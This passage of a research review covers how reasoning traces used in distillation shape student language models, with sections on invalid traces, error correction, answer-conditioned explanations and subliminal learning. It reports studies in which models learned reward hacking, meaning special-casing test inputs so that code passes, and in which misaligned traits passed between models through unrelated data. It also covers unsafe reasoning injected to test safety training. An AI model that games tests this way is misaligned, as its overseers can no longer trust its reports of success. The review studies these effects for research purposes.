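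The statistical test showed no significant link between correct traces and correct answers, but it covered only the two small students trained on incorrect traces, and that training had itself separated correct traces from correct answers.

### When a right answer has an invalid trace

Even the maths student trained on correct traces gave invalid traces for up to 31.6% of its right answers, with the highest rate on the longest problems, which had 23 operations.

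| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Valid trace | 1,626 | 109 |
| Invalid trace | 750 | 1,611 |

The answer was right 94% of the time when the trace was valid and 32% of the time when it was invalid. So even on the hardest problems, a valid trace was strong evidence of a right answer, though the reverse inference was much weaker.

Many of the mistakes were also harmless by chance. Of the 750 invalid traces, 377 parsed correctly and had correct arithmetic, but used a wrong input at some step. In 234 of these, the mistake did not change the step's result, usually because the wrong quantity had the same value as the right one. In another 119, a later step multiplied the wrong value by zero. In one problem, the student multiplies the number of a cheetah's organs by the number of cells in a different animal's organ, but the cheetah has zero organs, so the product is zero either way.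 Zeros are common in these problems, so such mistakes would probably be harmless less often in ordinary maths.

Almost all the other invalid traces either did not parse or used a symbol the student had never defined. Doubling the training length barely changed the share of right answers with invalid traces.

### Whether to read traces as thoughts

The dispute over these results is about what a reader can learn from a trace. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2026) argues that people should not treat traces as a record of how a model reached its answer. Student models can answer correctly after an invalid or irrelevant trace, so a plausible trace does not show that the model followed the steps in it.

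Researchers have made the same argument about length. A model can write a long trace for an easy problem, so a long trace doesn't always mean, as some people assume, that the model is working hard on a difficult one. When researchers gave a student model trained on mazes 100 grids with no walls between the start and the goal, it solved only five and often wrote until it ran out of space. The grids were trivial, but they looked nothing like the training mazes.

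Kambhampati and colleagues also warn against trusting traces too much. In a study by members of the group, people who saw a trace or a summary of one were more likely to accept a wrong answer than people who saw the answer alone. The researchers recommend checking solutions directly and not relying on traces to monitor models for safety. They accept that traces improve accuracy and that some may have a meaning people can interpret. They suggest that a trace works like an addition to the prompt, making a correct answer more likely whether or not the trace makes sense to a reader.

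Puduppully and colleagues provide further evidence that a trace can suggest more planning than the model did. The traces used to train student models on maths problems calculated only the quantities a question required. Earlier researchers had noticed the students doing the same and took this as a sign of planning. When Puduppully and colleagues instead trained a student on valid traces that calculated every quantity in the problem, only 40% of its traces on 15-operation problems contained no unnecessary calculations, compared with 99.9% for the standard student.

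The student trained on the longer traces solved 69% of the hardest problems (67% in a second run), against 58% for the other student. Extra calculations made those traces longer, which may have prepared the student for long problems. The unnecessary steps did no harm in this experiment, as long as each was correct.

This fits the main opposing argument, that a student needs correct traces to go beyond its training problems. In school maths, only traces with usable intermediate results worked on longer problems. The pretrained Qwen model also solved 99% of depth-first mazes with correct traces, compared with 77% with swapped ones.

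Kambhampati co-wrote the maze, maths, question-answering and position papers, so results from a separate group are useful. In *Protoreasoning in Tiny Transformers*, Valle and Reid (2026) trained models of about one million parameters on strings of nested brackets. One task was to find the path to the most deeply nested pair. The trace copies the string repeatedly, each time removing a pair that cannot be part of the answer.

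Traces raised accuracy from 80.5% to 98.0% on depths that had been left out of the middle of the training range, and from 50.9% to 66.7% on depths greater than any in training. On the shallowest strings, however, traces lowered accuracy from 39.6% to 21.6%, because these strings need more steps than any in training. Even correct traces did not teach the students a procedure they could extend to any length.

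Valle and Reid then replaced the content of each trace with dots. Accuracy on the middle depths fell to 4.3%, so the extra tokens alone could not explain the benefit. This was also far below the score without traces, so the dots themselves lowered accuracy. Swapped traces would have been a fairer comparison because they still look like normal traces.

In the same experiments, randomly leaving out 15% of the steps during training improved accuracy on this task. Gaps seriously damaged the worked solutions in *Mind the Gap*, but here each step contains the whole remaining string, so leaving one out removes nothing required for later steps.

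The two sides disagree more about how to describe the results than about the results themselves. Puduppully and colleagues' scrambled traces were useful to the student but meaningless to a reader, so a trace can be necessary for an answer without validly explaining it. Finding that a trace is invalid therefore does not show that the student did not use it.

### From small models to strong students

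A small model trained from scratch knows only what its training data teach, so it is useful for testing what traces can teach but poorly suited to testing elicitation. The maths students also saw about 51 million problems, and the swapped-trace student's traces were all irrelevant, so it had ample opportunity to learn that the trace did not matter. A developer fine-tuning a large model might use only a few thousand traces, most of them relevant, and the model has already learned from other text that written working usually helps. It may therefore keep relying on its trace even when the trace is wrong. In Li and colleagues' experiment with a 32-billion-parameter student, for example, inserting steps from other problems reduced accuracy below its starting level.

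Larger transformers can probably do more steps without writing them out, but the limit should still apply to them. A strong student could then ignore a swapped trace on any problem it can solve without written steps, and fail on problems that need them. The mazes do not test this well in Qwen3-8B, because it solved nearly all the familiar ones after training on answers alone. A better test would train a pretrained model on swapped traces for problems it can solve only with written steps.

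## Mistakes followed by corrections

Some traces contain a mistake followed by a correction, such as "4 × 6 = 26. No, that's wrong. 4 × 6 = 24." A student model that imitates this text learns to write 26 after "4 × 6 =", to reject a wrong step, and to correct it. The first behavior is harmful and the other two are useful, so it isn't obvious whether such traces teach a student to make errors or to recover from them.

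### Pretraining on retracted steps

In *Physics of Language Models*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) studied mistakes followed by corrections using iGSM, the artificial word problems that Puduppully and colleagues also used. Each step of a solution names a quantity and then calculates it. The most common mistake is naming a quantity before calculating everything it depends on.

Ye and colleagues deliberately added this mistake. At the start of each step, with a probability they call the *retry rate*, they inserted the name of a quantity that could not be calculated yet, followed by a marker that retracts it. After each insertion, they repeated the random draw, so a step could begin with several retracted mistakes. At a retry rate of 0.5, the solutions contain on average one mistake per correct step.

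They pretrained a model from scratch at each mistake rate, always on the same number of tokens, so models with more mistakes in their data saw fewer problems. In some versions, they masked the mistakes to avoid training the model to write them. The training problems had at most 15 operations. The table gives accuracy on problems with 23 operations and average accuracy across all their tests, which include other versions of the problems.

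| Retry rate | 23 operations | 23 operations, masked | All tests | All tests, masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no mistakes) | 77.7% | | 91.8% | |
| 0.05 | 83.9% | 78.5% | 93.3% | 93.1% |
| 0.1 | 90.6% | 87.5% | 94.9% | 94.8% |
| 0.2 | 91.6% | 87.8% | 96.2% | 96.3% |
| 0.5 | 93.6% | 94.8% | 97.5% | 97.7% |

Accuracy rose with the number of mistakes, and masking the mistakes made almost no difference on average. The models also did not learn to make mistakes. At a retry rate of 0.2 without masking, they retracted fewer than 0.3 steps per problem, even on long problems. At 0.5, they retracted between two and four, and masking reduced that number.

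This follows from the earlier argument about random errors. Ye and colleagues give the example of a step with two correct choices and eight wrong ones. At a retry rate of 0.5, each correct choice has a probability of 25% and each wrong one about 6%, so a model that writes its most likely token chooses correctly. It uses what it learned about retraction only in the rare cases when it makes a mistake.

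Ordinary maths solutions don't record which quantities can be calculated at each step, so Ye and colleagues also tried a kind of mistake that is easier to generate. They named a quantity from a later step and then retracted it, although the model could sometimes have calculated it already. At a retry rate of 0.1, this raised the average over all tests to 95.5%, but at 0.5 the average fell to 74.6%. Near the end of a solution only one or two later steps remain, so at a high rate the same false mistake appears about as often as the right step and voting no longer removes it. Drawing the false mistakes from the whole problem made them more varied and did less harm at 0.5 (88.9%), but the best average was only 93.5%.

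### Noticing a mistake and fixing it

A model can have information about a mistake without being able to fix it. Ye and colleagues trained a small classifier on the internal activations of a model that had been trained only on error-free solutions. The classifier was 99% accurate at telling whether a quantity was ready to calculate, and it detected about 60% of the much rarer cases where the model had just named a quantity too early.

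The researchers then used this classifier while the model was writing. Whenever the classifier detected a mistake, the model deleted the step and tried again, up to ten times per solution. Accuracy on problems with 23 operations rose only from 78% to 80%. A perfect detector helped much more, so the gain was small partly because the classifier missed some mistakes.

Adding the skill after pretraining was also difficult. Ye and colleagues took the model trained on error-free solutions and fine-tuned it with LoRA on solutions with a retry rate of 0.2. With the fewest added parameters, accuracy on 23-operation problems fell from 77.7% to 63.3%, and with the most it reached only 78.8%. Masking mattered more in fine-tuning, where it raised the lowest score to 74.3%. The fine-tuning was about as long as pretraining, so a shortage of examples can't explain the failure.

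Updating all the model's parameters did work, raising accuracy to 88.3%, but it took as many tokens as the original pretraining. Ye and colleagues suggest that finding an alternative after a mistake requires a model to change its internal calculation, perhaps by more than LoRA can. They recommend including corrected mistakes in pretraining data.

### Artificial errors and the model's own

*Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (Wu, Kapur and colleagues, 2025) takes its method from self-driving cars. A driving model trained only on good driving gradually drifted until it straddled the lane boundary, because its training included few examples of returning to the lane. Its developers fixed this by moving the simulated camera off course during training and teaching the model to steer back.

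Wu and colleagues planted errors in reasoning traces and trained three models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters to correct them, using four-digit multiplication and small Sudoku puzzles. One trace adds 9,872 and 86,380 and gets 106,252, continues with "Ah! I made a mistake", and then gives the correct sum, 96,252. The researchers masked the wrong sum but trained the models on the acknowledgment and the correction. A fifth of the traces contained one to four such errors, and the rest were correct.

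Compared with training only on correct traces, this raised accuracy on multiplication by less than 5 percentage points. On Sudoku it added roughly 10 points for the Qwen and Llama students and nothing for Gemma.

To find out why, the researchers cut traces off right after the first error and let the students continue. Some of the errors were planted. The others came from copies of the same models that had trained only on correct traces, so these errors were similar to the students' own mistakes.

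| Student and task | Response | Planted errors | Natural errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, multiplication | Flags the error | 100% | 78% |
| Qwen, multiplication | Corrects the error | 99% | 40% |
| Gemma, multiplication | Flags the error | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen, Sudoku | Flags the error | 94% | 8% |

When Qwen failed to correct a natural error in multiplication, it repeated the same wrong result 25% of the time. Out of every 100 natural errors, it therefore repeated about 15, and it flagged 38 without fixing them. Wu and colleagues write elsewhere that a student that flags an error without fixing it almost always repeats it. If these figures are right, that can't be true of Qwen on multiplication, though repetition was clearly common.

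The program that planted the errors could produce realistic ones. Given 10,000 attempts at a step, it reproduced the exact natural error in at least 95% of cases for every model. Wu and colleagues conclude that the problem was the context in which the planted errors appeared. The program placed errors at random, whereas a model makes particular errors in particular places.

A planted error is usually in a step the student can calculate correctly, so it contradicts what the student would have written. A natural error occurs where the student's own calculation goes wrong, and repeating the calculation is likely to give the same result. This is consistent with the repeated errors, although Wu and colleagues do not establish the internal mechanism. They suggest that a student may learn to check a step without learning to use the check to change its calculation. More random sampling hardly improved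 the correction rate.

The mistakes in iGSM are easier to repair, because a model that has named the wrong quantity can name another, while a sum has only one right result. Ye and colleagues' models also learned to calculate and to correct at the same time, while Wu and colleagues' students already had calculating habits. Wu and colleagues added Sudoku because checking for a wrong move is much easier than finding a right one, but Qwen still flagged only 8% of natural errors, so ease of checking is not enough by itself.

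Training on the student's own mistakes would avoid the mismatch, but it requires a reliable way to find them. A related mismatch arises in the corrections, because students can't reliably reproduce a teacher's way of recovering. *Failure Profiling and Reachable Trajectory Selection for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) addresses this by sorting a student's failures by type and selecting corrections that the student could plausibly have written itself.

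### When a stronger model continues a weaker one's mistakes

*Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026) tested whether a stronger model notices and corrects a weaker model's errors when it continues the weaker model's solution. The teacher had 4 billion parameters and the student had 1.7 billion. The researchers took 85 of the student's failed solutions to problems that the teacher usually solved, cut each one at several points, and had the teacher continue from there.

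Working from scratch, the teacher was right 82% of the time and reached the student's wrong answer 1% of the time. When it was given about the first seven-eighths of the student's wrong solution to continue, it was right 29% of the time and reached the student's wrong answer 35% of the time. The teacher was right at least 93% of the time when it continued the student's correct solutions, so the length of the text did not cause the drop.

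Yet when the researchers asked the teacher to list the errors in the failed solutions, 73% to 81% of those it listed were genuine, according to a larger model that had the correct answers. The teacher could often identify errors that it would otherwise have followed, though these percentages don't show how many it missed.

The problem affects *on-policy distillation*, in which the student writes a solution and trains on the teacher's probabilities for each token. If the teacher follows the student's mistakes, it rewards the student for continuing them. To avoid this, the researchers gave the teacher the correct answer and had it write a critique of each failed solution. The student kept its text up to the last error and used the critique to rewrite the rest. The teacher then scored the rewrite with access to the critique, while the student trained without it.

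With the critique, the teacher reached the right answer from 67% of the points tested late in the rewritten solutions, compared with 14% in the originals. The student's average score on six maths tests rose from 50.1% with ordinary on-policy distillation to 54.7%. Replacing the critique and the answer with generic feedback lowered the average by only 1.5 points. Much of the benefit therefore did not depend on a detailed correction. Giving the student the answer without a critique lowered the average by 5.9 points. The researchers think this student learned to state answers without deriving them.

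Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, found similar behaviour with harmful requests. They took the first 200 words of reasoning from a model with 1.5 billion parameters, which answered 14% of the requests safely, and made larger models continue from them. A related model with 32 billion parameters went from answering 72% of the requests safely to 35%. When the small model continued from the large one's reasoning, its share of safe answers rose to 51%.

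More capable models are not reliably better at resisting flawed reasoning in the text they are continuing. *Off-Trajectory Reasoning* (2025) tested 15 open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters and found that those with higher benchmark scores were often more easily misled by distracting reasoning in their traces. A strong model may therefore discard scattered errors in its training data but still follow an unmarked error in the text it is continuing.

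### Rewarding recovery from a flawed start

Peng and colleagues designed a training method, RECAP, around this weakness. They start some of the student's traces with flawed reasoning from another model, let the student write the rest, and reward it based on the final response. Traces for harmful requests start with unsafe reasoning, and traces for harmless requests start with reasoning that favours refusal, so the student has to reject the opening to earn a high reward. Only the tokens that the student writes contribute to the training updates, so it is never trained to produce the flawed text.

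The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter student on 5,000 prompts: 1,000 harmful ones, 1,000 harmless ones easily mistaken for harmful, and 3,000 maths problems without flawed openings. They compared RECAP with fine-tuning and with ordinary reinforcement learning on the same prompts.

| Training | Safe answers to harmful requests | Same requests, unsafe opening | Safe answers to disguised requests | Helpfulness on harmless requests | MATH-500 |
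|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | 45.1% | 24.4% | 90.4% | 81.0% |
| Fine-tuning | 73.5% | 57.5% | 71.6% | 80.0% | 81.9% |
| Reinforcement learning | 96.8% | 79.2% | 72.9% | 78.0% | 82.2% |
| RECAP | 99.7% | 98.7% | 88.8% | 91.9% | 83.6% |

RECAP added only 3 points to ordinary reinforcement learning on plain harmful requests. It helped far more when the test supplied an unsafe opening, as expected from the training. The 16-point gain on disguised requests is better evidence of a general skill, because that test contained no flawed openings. The student also became more willing to answer harmless requests, so it had not simply learned to refuse. When an attacker replaced the student's entire reasoning with unsafe text, 98% of its answers were still safe, compared with 70% after ordinary reinforcement learning.

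Adding flawed openings to half the safety prompts worked better than adding them to all. When every prompt had a flawed opening, the student had no normal starts to practise on and did not learn to begin safe reasoning on its own. Safe openings gave worse results than no openings, probably because the student could earn its reward by following them.

A Qwen student did about as well with flawed openings from a small Llama model as with those from a Qwen-based one, so the flawed reasoning did not have to come from a model like the student. This result is compatible with Wu and colleagues' finding that other errors do not prepare a student for its own, because rejecting an unsafe plan does not require redoing a calculation that the student gets wrong, and the student in RECAP writes its own recovery instead of imitating a supplied one.

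*Can Large Language Models Improve Accuracy on Mathematical Tasks Using Flawed Thinking?* (Amjith, Dusad and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to competition maths. Each flawed opening is a single step with exactly one error. A *calculation error* might be a flipped sign or a dropped term, while a *reasoning error* is a misapplied rule or an unjustified inference. One opening gives the interior angle of a regular $n$-sided polygon as $180n/(n-2)$ degrees instead of the correct $180(n-2)/n$.

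The student, Qwen3-4B, continued from these openings and received a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and −1 otherwise. The researchers instructed it to correct any errors it noticed. They tested each version on 100 problems, with and without a flawed opening.

| Reinforcement learning | Problems solved, clean | Problems solved, flawed opening |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31 | 20 |
| Without flawed openings | 41 | 19 |
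| Calculation errors | 37 | 21 |
| Reasoning errors | 38 | 23 |
| Both kinds | 41 | 24 |

A model trained on both kinds of error did as well on clean problems as one trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, and it solved five more problems with flawed openings. Amjith and colleagues suggest that reasoning errors teach more than calculation errors because the model has to judge whether a step is logical. But the scores for the two error types differ by only two problems, and each score has a standard error of about 4 or 5 points. The researchers acknowledge that the results for flawed and ordinary training overlap.

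The training was also brief, with 150 updates and two attempts per problem. Because the algorithm was GRPO, the student learned nothing from a problem when both attempts followed the error. The experiment gives little reason to think that flawed openings harm ordinary maths ability, but it is too small to show that they improve recovery.

### Learning recovery by imitation and by reward

If reinforcement learning can produce a model that recovers from errors, a student might learn the skill with less compute by imitating that model's traces, but the evidence so far is discouraging. In controlled comparisons of teachers, *Off-Trajectory Reasoning* found that students inherit a teacher's poor recovery even when every trace they train on is correct. Filtering out traces with wrong answers would not reveal this weakness, because a correct trace may contain no mistake to recover from.

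Anand (2026) inserted arithmetic errors into models' reasoning on school maths problems. The teacher models DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, which were trained with reinforcement learning, corrected the errors up to 90.2% of the time. Qwen and Llama students fine-tuned on such teachers' traces often left the error uncorrected but still gave the right answer. This happened 47.8% of the time with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen student and 44.8% with a 70-billion-parameter Llama student, and the rate rose with model size.

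The students did not copy the error into their answers, but they had not learned to repair it either. Like Wang and colleagues' tiny transformers, they may have ignored the faulty step. They still needed to write a trace, because their accuracy fell to 33.9% without one. Anand concludes that fine-tuning does not pass on the teachers' ability to check their reasoning. But the teachers and students also differ in size and pretraining, so the training method may not explain the whole gap.

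Reinforcement learning can also undo the effects of unmarked errors, as Misra and colleagues found with corrupt traces. Across all 361 versions of their training data, accuracy after fine-tuning had almost no correlation with accuracy after reinforcement learning. The correlation coefficient was between −0.06 and 0.00, depending on how many attempts they allowed per problem.

Part of reinforcement learning's advantage probably comes from the student practising on its own errors, in the places where it makes them. RECAP suggests that the reward also matters, because its student learned to recover from another model's errors. None of these experiments separates the two causes. One way to do so would be to give the same student the same flawed openings, then compare training it to imitate a supplied repair with rewarding it for reaching the right result.

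The reward also has to be based on correct answers, as it was in Misra et al. and Amjith et al. If a weak supervisor's answer key contained the same mistake as the flawed opening, the student would be rewarded for following the mistake rather than correcting it.

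## Right answers reached by bad reasoning

Answer filtering removes only traces with wrong answers, so it keeps bad reasoning that reaches a right one. Hand checks and synthetic maths tests found invalid steps behind right answers, and these were mostly mistakes. A trace can also contain a plan the supervisor would reject, or an explanation its writer invented to fit an answer they already had.

### Honest code written under a prompt to cheat

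In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025) trained a model only on honest solutions to programming problems, and it cheated more afterwards. Each problem had several test cases, one of which expected a wrong result, so a correct program would fail that test. The only way to pass every test was *special-casing*, writing code that checks for a particular test input and returns the expected result. This is a form of *reward hacking*, or exploiting the way a task is scored instead of doing the task.

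The experiment had three steps:

1. The researchers told GPT-4o-mini to pass the tests even if it had to special-case, and warned that it would get no reward otherwise. Another model judged that 28% of the resulting solutions special-cased.
2. They sampled ten solutions per problem, selected honest ones and discarded any special-casing that remained. This left 146 examples. Reading through many of them by hand, they found and removed two or three special-cased solutions that the judge had missed.
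3. They fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on the honest solutions, including the reasoning, but deleted the instruction that had encouraged special-casing.

On new problems of the same kind, the student special-cased significantly more often than before training. A control student trained on the same solutions with the instruction left in place special-cased less often, so the increase came from combining these traces with a neutral prompt.

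The researchers also trained students only on special-cased solutions. When the instruction was kept, these students special-cased only slightly more than students trained on honest solutions without it. When it was deleted, they special-cased more than any other group. One reader objected to the first comparison because a student that sees the instruction during training may learn to special-case only when told to. The objection is fair, but it doesn't affect the main result, which compares honest solutions with and without the instruction.

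Undetected cheating in the training data is unlikely to explain the effect, because Azarbal and colleagues first saw it in a multiple-choice version, where the model picked either an honest or a special-cased program and no judge was needed.

The reasoning was more suspect than the code. The model mentioned the test cases in half of the traces, stated an intention to pass them in 32%, and noticed that one was wrong in 20%. In one example, a test gives the minimum of 10, 20 and 0 as 20. The model points out the error, considers adding a condition to work around it, and then writes a correct program. Most traces were milder. The researchers picked ten at random and considered two suspicious, one borderline and seven innocent.

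### How honest answers could teach cheating

Azarbal and colleagues conclude that training on reasoning about the tests made the student more likely to special-case, even though every trace ended in an honest solution. A reader suggested that training may change the student's reasoning more than its answers, because the student has strong expectations about the final program and much weaker ones about the reasoning before it. The student also tends to keep its answers consistent with its reasoning, so more thinking about how to pass tests would lead to more special-casing.

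Some made-up numbers show how this could work. Suppose a student model reasons about passing the tests in 10% of its solutions and special-cases in half of those, so 5% of all its solutions special-case. After training, it reasons about the tests in 40% of its solutions and special-cases in 30% of those. The overall rate of special-casing has risen to 12%, even though every training example discouraged it. If another student started out reasoning about the tests in 80% of its solutions and special-casing in half of those, training that brought it to the same 40% and 30% would lower its overall rate from 40% to 12%.

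Results from other models fit this pattern. Training on GPT-4o-mini's honest solutions without the instruction increased special-casing in GPT-4o. It reduced special-casing in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had special-cased often before training. In every model, deleting the instruction still led to more special-casing than keeping it.

Another reader suspected that filtering had selected unusual problems. On some problems, models have little reason to special-case, so talking about it may be the closest they come to cheating. If the filter kept mostly these problems, it would favour traces that come as close to cheating as the problem allows. Azarbal and colleagues replied that they sampled ten solutions per problem and often got an honest one even where special-casing was common. This weakens the explanation but doesn't rule it out.

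The effect should not last under the fine-tuning loss, because no training example special-cases and a student that fully matched the data would never do it on similar problems. One reader therefore expected longer training to push the rate of special-casing below where it started, perhaps towards zero. The experiment may have measured the student after it had learned the new reasoning but before it had learned that this reasoning always ends honestly.

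The researchers do not think this mechanism explains reward hacking in today's leading models. But they worry that any training that makes a model think about cheating could have the same effect, no matter how accurately the supervisor detects cheating in the answers. Turner thinks the result supports the view that training reinforces both an answer and the thinking that led to it. A commenter pointed out that the experiment supports a narrower claim, that fine-tuning on written reasoning makes similar reasoning more likely. The student may produce that text through a different internal calculation from the one that produced the original.

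### Traits that pass through unrelated data

The cheating instruction might also have influenced the honest solutions in ways no reader could see. Cloud and colleagues (2025) had already shown a similar effect, which they called *subliminal learning*. They told a teacher model that it loved a certain animal, had it continue lists of random numbers, and fine-tuned a student model on them. The student sometimes came to prefer the same animal, even though the lists contained only numbers. Some misaligned behaviour can pass between models in the same way.

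Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) explain in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* why numbers can contain this information. Suppose the student starts as a copy of the teacher without the teacher's instruction. The loss is lowest when the student's probabilities match the teacher's. If the student's parameters stay fixed, giving it the teacher's instruction makes the probabilities match. No other instruction fits the data better, even if the teacher's instruction is about cats and the data are numbers. Fine-tuning changes the student's parameters but not its instruction, so the student can lower the loss by behaving as if it had the teacher's instruction.

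Hu and colleagues used this to search for the hidden instruction. Their method produced an instruction naming the right animal in 18 of 20 runs on lists from teachers that preferred cats, dogs, eagles or owls. The method sometimes worked even on data that had not changed the student's preferences, so a dataset can contain a trait that a particular student does not pick up.

The argument requires the teacher and student to respond to the instruction in the same way, which helps explain why subliminal learning is most consistent when both start from the same model. A different model may associate cats with other numbers, or with none. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, found that adding random noise to the weights of both teacher and student increased the transfer by a factor of 1.9 in Gemma and 1.3 in Llama. They take this as evidence that the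 signal depends on details of the weights unrelated to meaning. However, Hu and colleagues cite later work in which traits passed between different models when the teacher answered a broad range of questions instead of only continuing number lists.

The effect is also fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on lists from a teacher model that favoured wolves. Before training, the student named wolves in 8.9% of its answers about favourite animals. After training, the best-performing student named them in 50.4% of its answers with Qwen's default system prompt, a short standing instruction that says which model it is. Without that prompt at test time, the same student named wolves in only 12.9%. The effect grew and then shrank as LoRA added more parameters, and it disappeared when the researchers trained all of the model's parameters.

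Their title may go too far, because subliminal learning does not seem to be limited to LoRA. Hu and colleagues produced it by training only the student's embedding matrix, the table that turns tokens into vectors, and this worked even in models that had shown no effect with the usual LoRA method. How the student is trained still clearly matters a great deal.

Subliminal learning is unlikely to account for all of the special-casing, because GPT-4o-mini's traces also affected other models and openly discussed the tests. It may have added to the effect in GPT-4o-mini, where the increase was largest. Before anyone had run the experiment, Azarbal guessed that if filtering halved the share of traces that mention tests, the effect would shrink by 40% in GPT-4o-mini and by 70% in the other models. This gives a rough idea of how much of the effect the researchers attributed to the visible reasoning.

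### Explanations written backwards from the answer

Developers often create another kind of suspect trace unintentionally. When a model can't solve a training problem, they show it the correct answer and ask for reasoning that leads to it. The resulting trace passes the answer filter almost automatically.

In *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured the harm this does. Qwen3-8B wrote solutions to the same 935 maths problems twice, once without being given the answer and once after being given the answer and asked to arrive at it. Every solution in both sets was correct. The researchers then trained one copy of Qwen3-8B on each set.

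| Test | Answer hidden from the writer | Answer shown to the writer |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 95.4% | 90.5% |
| MATH-500, easiest problems | 95.3% | 95.3% |
| MATH-500, all problems | 95.1% | 78.9% |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 71.7% | 44.4% |

The untrained model scored 95.2% on MATH-500. Training on its own honest solutions barely changed that score, while training on the backward explanations lowered it substantially. The scores are averages over three training runs, and the gap on MATH-500 was between 15.6 and 16.6 points in each run.

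The backward explanations were shorter, but length was not the cause. When the researchers shortened the honest traces to the same length and kept the correct answers, the student still scored 95.0%, so stopping a derivation early evidently did little harm.

The student did much worse when its training traces gave the answer early. In 47.4% of the backward explanations, the answer appeared within the first fifth of the reasoning, compared with 26.6% of the honest traces. Lee and colleagues separated the backward explanations that gave the answer this early from the rest and trained a student on each group. In one run, the student trained on early-answer traces scored 64.2%, while the student trained on the rest scored 86.2%. Students trained on honest solutions to the same two groups of problems scored 94.0% and 94.8%, so the choice of problems explains little of the difference.

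They then took each early-answer trace and deleted the line that first stated the answer. That line was typically about 1.4% of the text, yet deleting it raised the student's score from 64.2% to 88.8%.

A writer who knows the answer can safely put it first, but a student facing a new problem has to guess. The habit did carry over to new problems. When the student finished its reasoning, its final answer appeared in the first fifth of that reasoning 48.7% of the time, compared with 36.5% for the student trained on honest traces. Among its wrong solutions the figure was 74.2%, though this does not prove that guessing caused the errors, because the student may guess early more often on hard problems. It also wrote longer solutions than the student trained on honest traces and failed to reach any answer on 7.4% of problems, compared with 0.4%. Students trained on Ding and colleagues' rewritten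 traces, which moved conclusions ahead of their reasoning, had done worse too.

Seeing the answer did much less harm than being asked to argue towards it. With the answer still visible, an instruction to derive the solution first raised the student's score to 90.7%, and two more neutral instructions raised it to 93.7% and 94.3%. Telling the model to disregard the answer may be worse. *Measuring and Mitigating Post-hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) reports that such instructions tied the reasoning more closely to the answer, and recommends having the model write an abstract outline first.

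Models also force their reasoning when the target answer is wrong. *Many Paths to the Same Mistake* (2026) asked models to reconstruct how a pupil might have reached a particular wrong answer. One model correctly worked out 18, then changed the calculation for no reason to get the required 36. A trace like this doesn't accurately represent a real misconception, and experimenters who create flawed traces this way may be testing students on something no teacher would write.

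Unlike the preference for cats, the damage did not depend on a shared starting model. Backward explanations from a Llama-based Nemotron model lowered Qwen3-8B's score by 14.8 points, and those from GLM-Z1-9B lowered it by 10.2. When eight models each trained on their own explanations, the loss ranged from 1.2 to 29.8 points. It was largest for models that stated the answer much earlier when they could see it than when they could not (a correlation of 0.96). Programming scores fell by about 9 points, but scores did not fall on multiple-choice tests of knowledge and science, where a student can often pick an option without a long derivation.

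### When showing the answer helps

Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Answer*, found that showing the answer helped in a different kind of task, where student models answered questions by combining facts from supplied passages. When a student's attempt failed, a larger model received the attempt and the correct answer and repaired the reasoning. The researchers then gave the candidate repairs to a frozen copy of the student and chose one from which it could recover the right answer.

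With repaired traces, Qwen3-8B answered 58.4% of questions correctly on MuSiQue, the dataset it trained on, and 68.6% on 2WikiMultiHopQA, which it had not trained on. With the original traces, it scored 57.7% and 62.6%. Repairing failed attempts therefore helped mainly on the unfamiliar dataset.

The two findings are compatible. The passages already contain the supporting facts, so the repairing model has to connect them but does not have to invent a derivation. It also starts from a real attempt. When Li, Shi and colleagues withheld that attempt and asked for a new trace, the score on 2WikiMultiHopQA dropped to 48.3%, below the untrained student's 51.6%. The comparisons also differ, because a repaired trace replaces a failure, whereas most of Lee and colleagues' backward explanations were compared with correct traces written without seeing the answer. But even when Lee and colleagues showed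 the answer only for problems the model had failed, adding the explanations lowered the maths score by 4.0 points.

### Why habits pass more easily than slips

These students picked up tendencies (sometimes called *dispositions*) that answer filtering could not detect, such as considering how to satisfy a test or committing to an answer early. This seems at first to conflict with other experiments, in which strong students discarded many arithmetic errors.

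But a disposition is more like a systematic error than a random slip, because it affects many traces in the same way, and it leaves the training answers correct. Pretraining also does less to prevent a student model from learning it. The student may almost always give 24 as the answer to 4 × 6 but have no strong tendency either way on whether to think about the tests before writing a program.

A student model can quickly learn to rely on a cue that accompanies correct answers, as an experiment without reasoning traces shows. In *Correct Labels Are Not Enough*, Jia and Wu (2026) trained models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions in which the tag "Reward: 5" always marked the correct option. When they moved the tag to a wrong option, the models chose that option 97% to 100% of the time. The effect was just as strong with a nonsense word in place of "Reward". Without any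 tag, the models still answered 72% to 78% of the questions correctly, so an ordinary test would not have exposed the problem. On another set of questions, Qwen3-8B followed a misplaced tag 94.6% of the time if the tag had always marked the correct option in training, but only 5.3% of the time if it had done so for half the questions.

Copying a habit into the trace doesn't always affect the answer. The student models trained on swapped maze traces learned to write irrelevant searches but still solved the mazes. A habit is more dangerous when the answer depends on the reasoning that contains it, as was probably the case when a student stated an answer early and then tried to justify it.

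The evidence that students absorb an inclination to cheat is more limited than the evidence on backward explanations. It comes from 146 examples in one programming environment, and the researchers did not train a student on the honest programs without their reasoning. Several readers asked for that control, and one expected most of the extra special-casing to disappear. Paraphrasing the traces to remove any mention of tests would also be a useful check. If special-casing still increased in GPT-4o-mini but not in other models, subliminal learning would become the more likely explanation.

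## Whether ignoring a supervisor's errors means ignoring its intent

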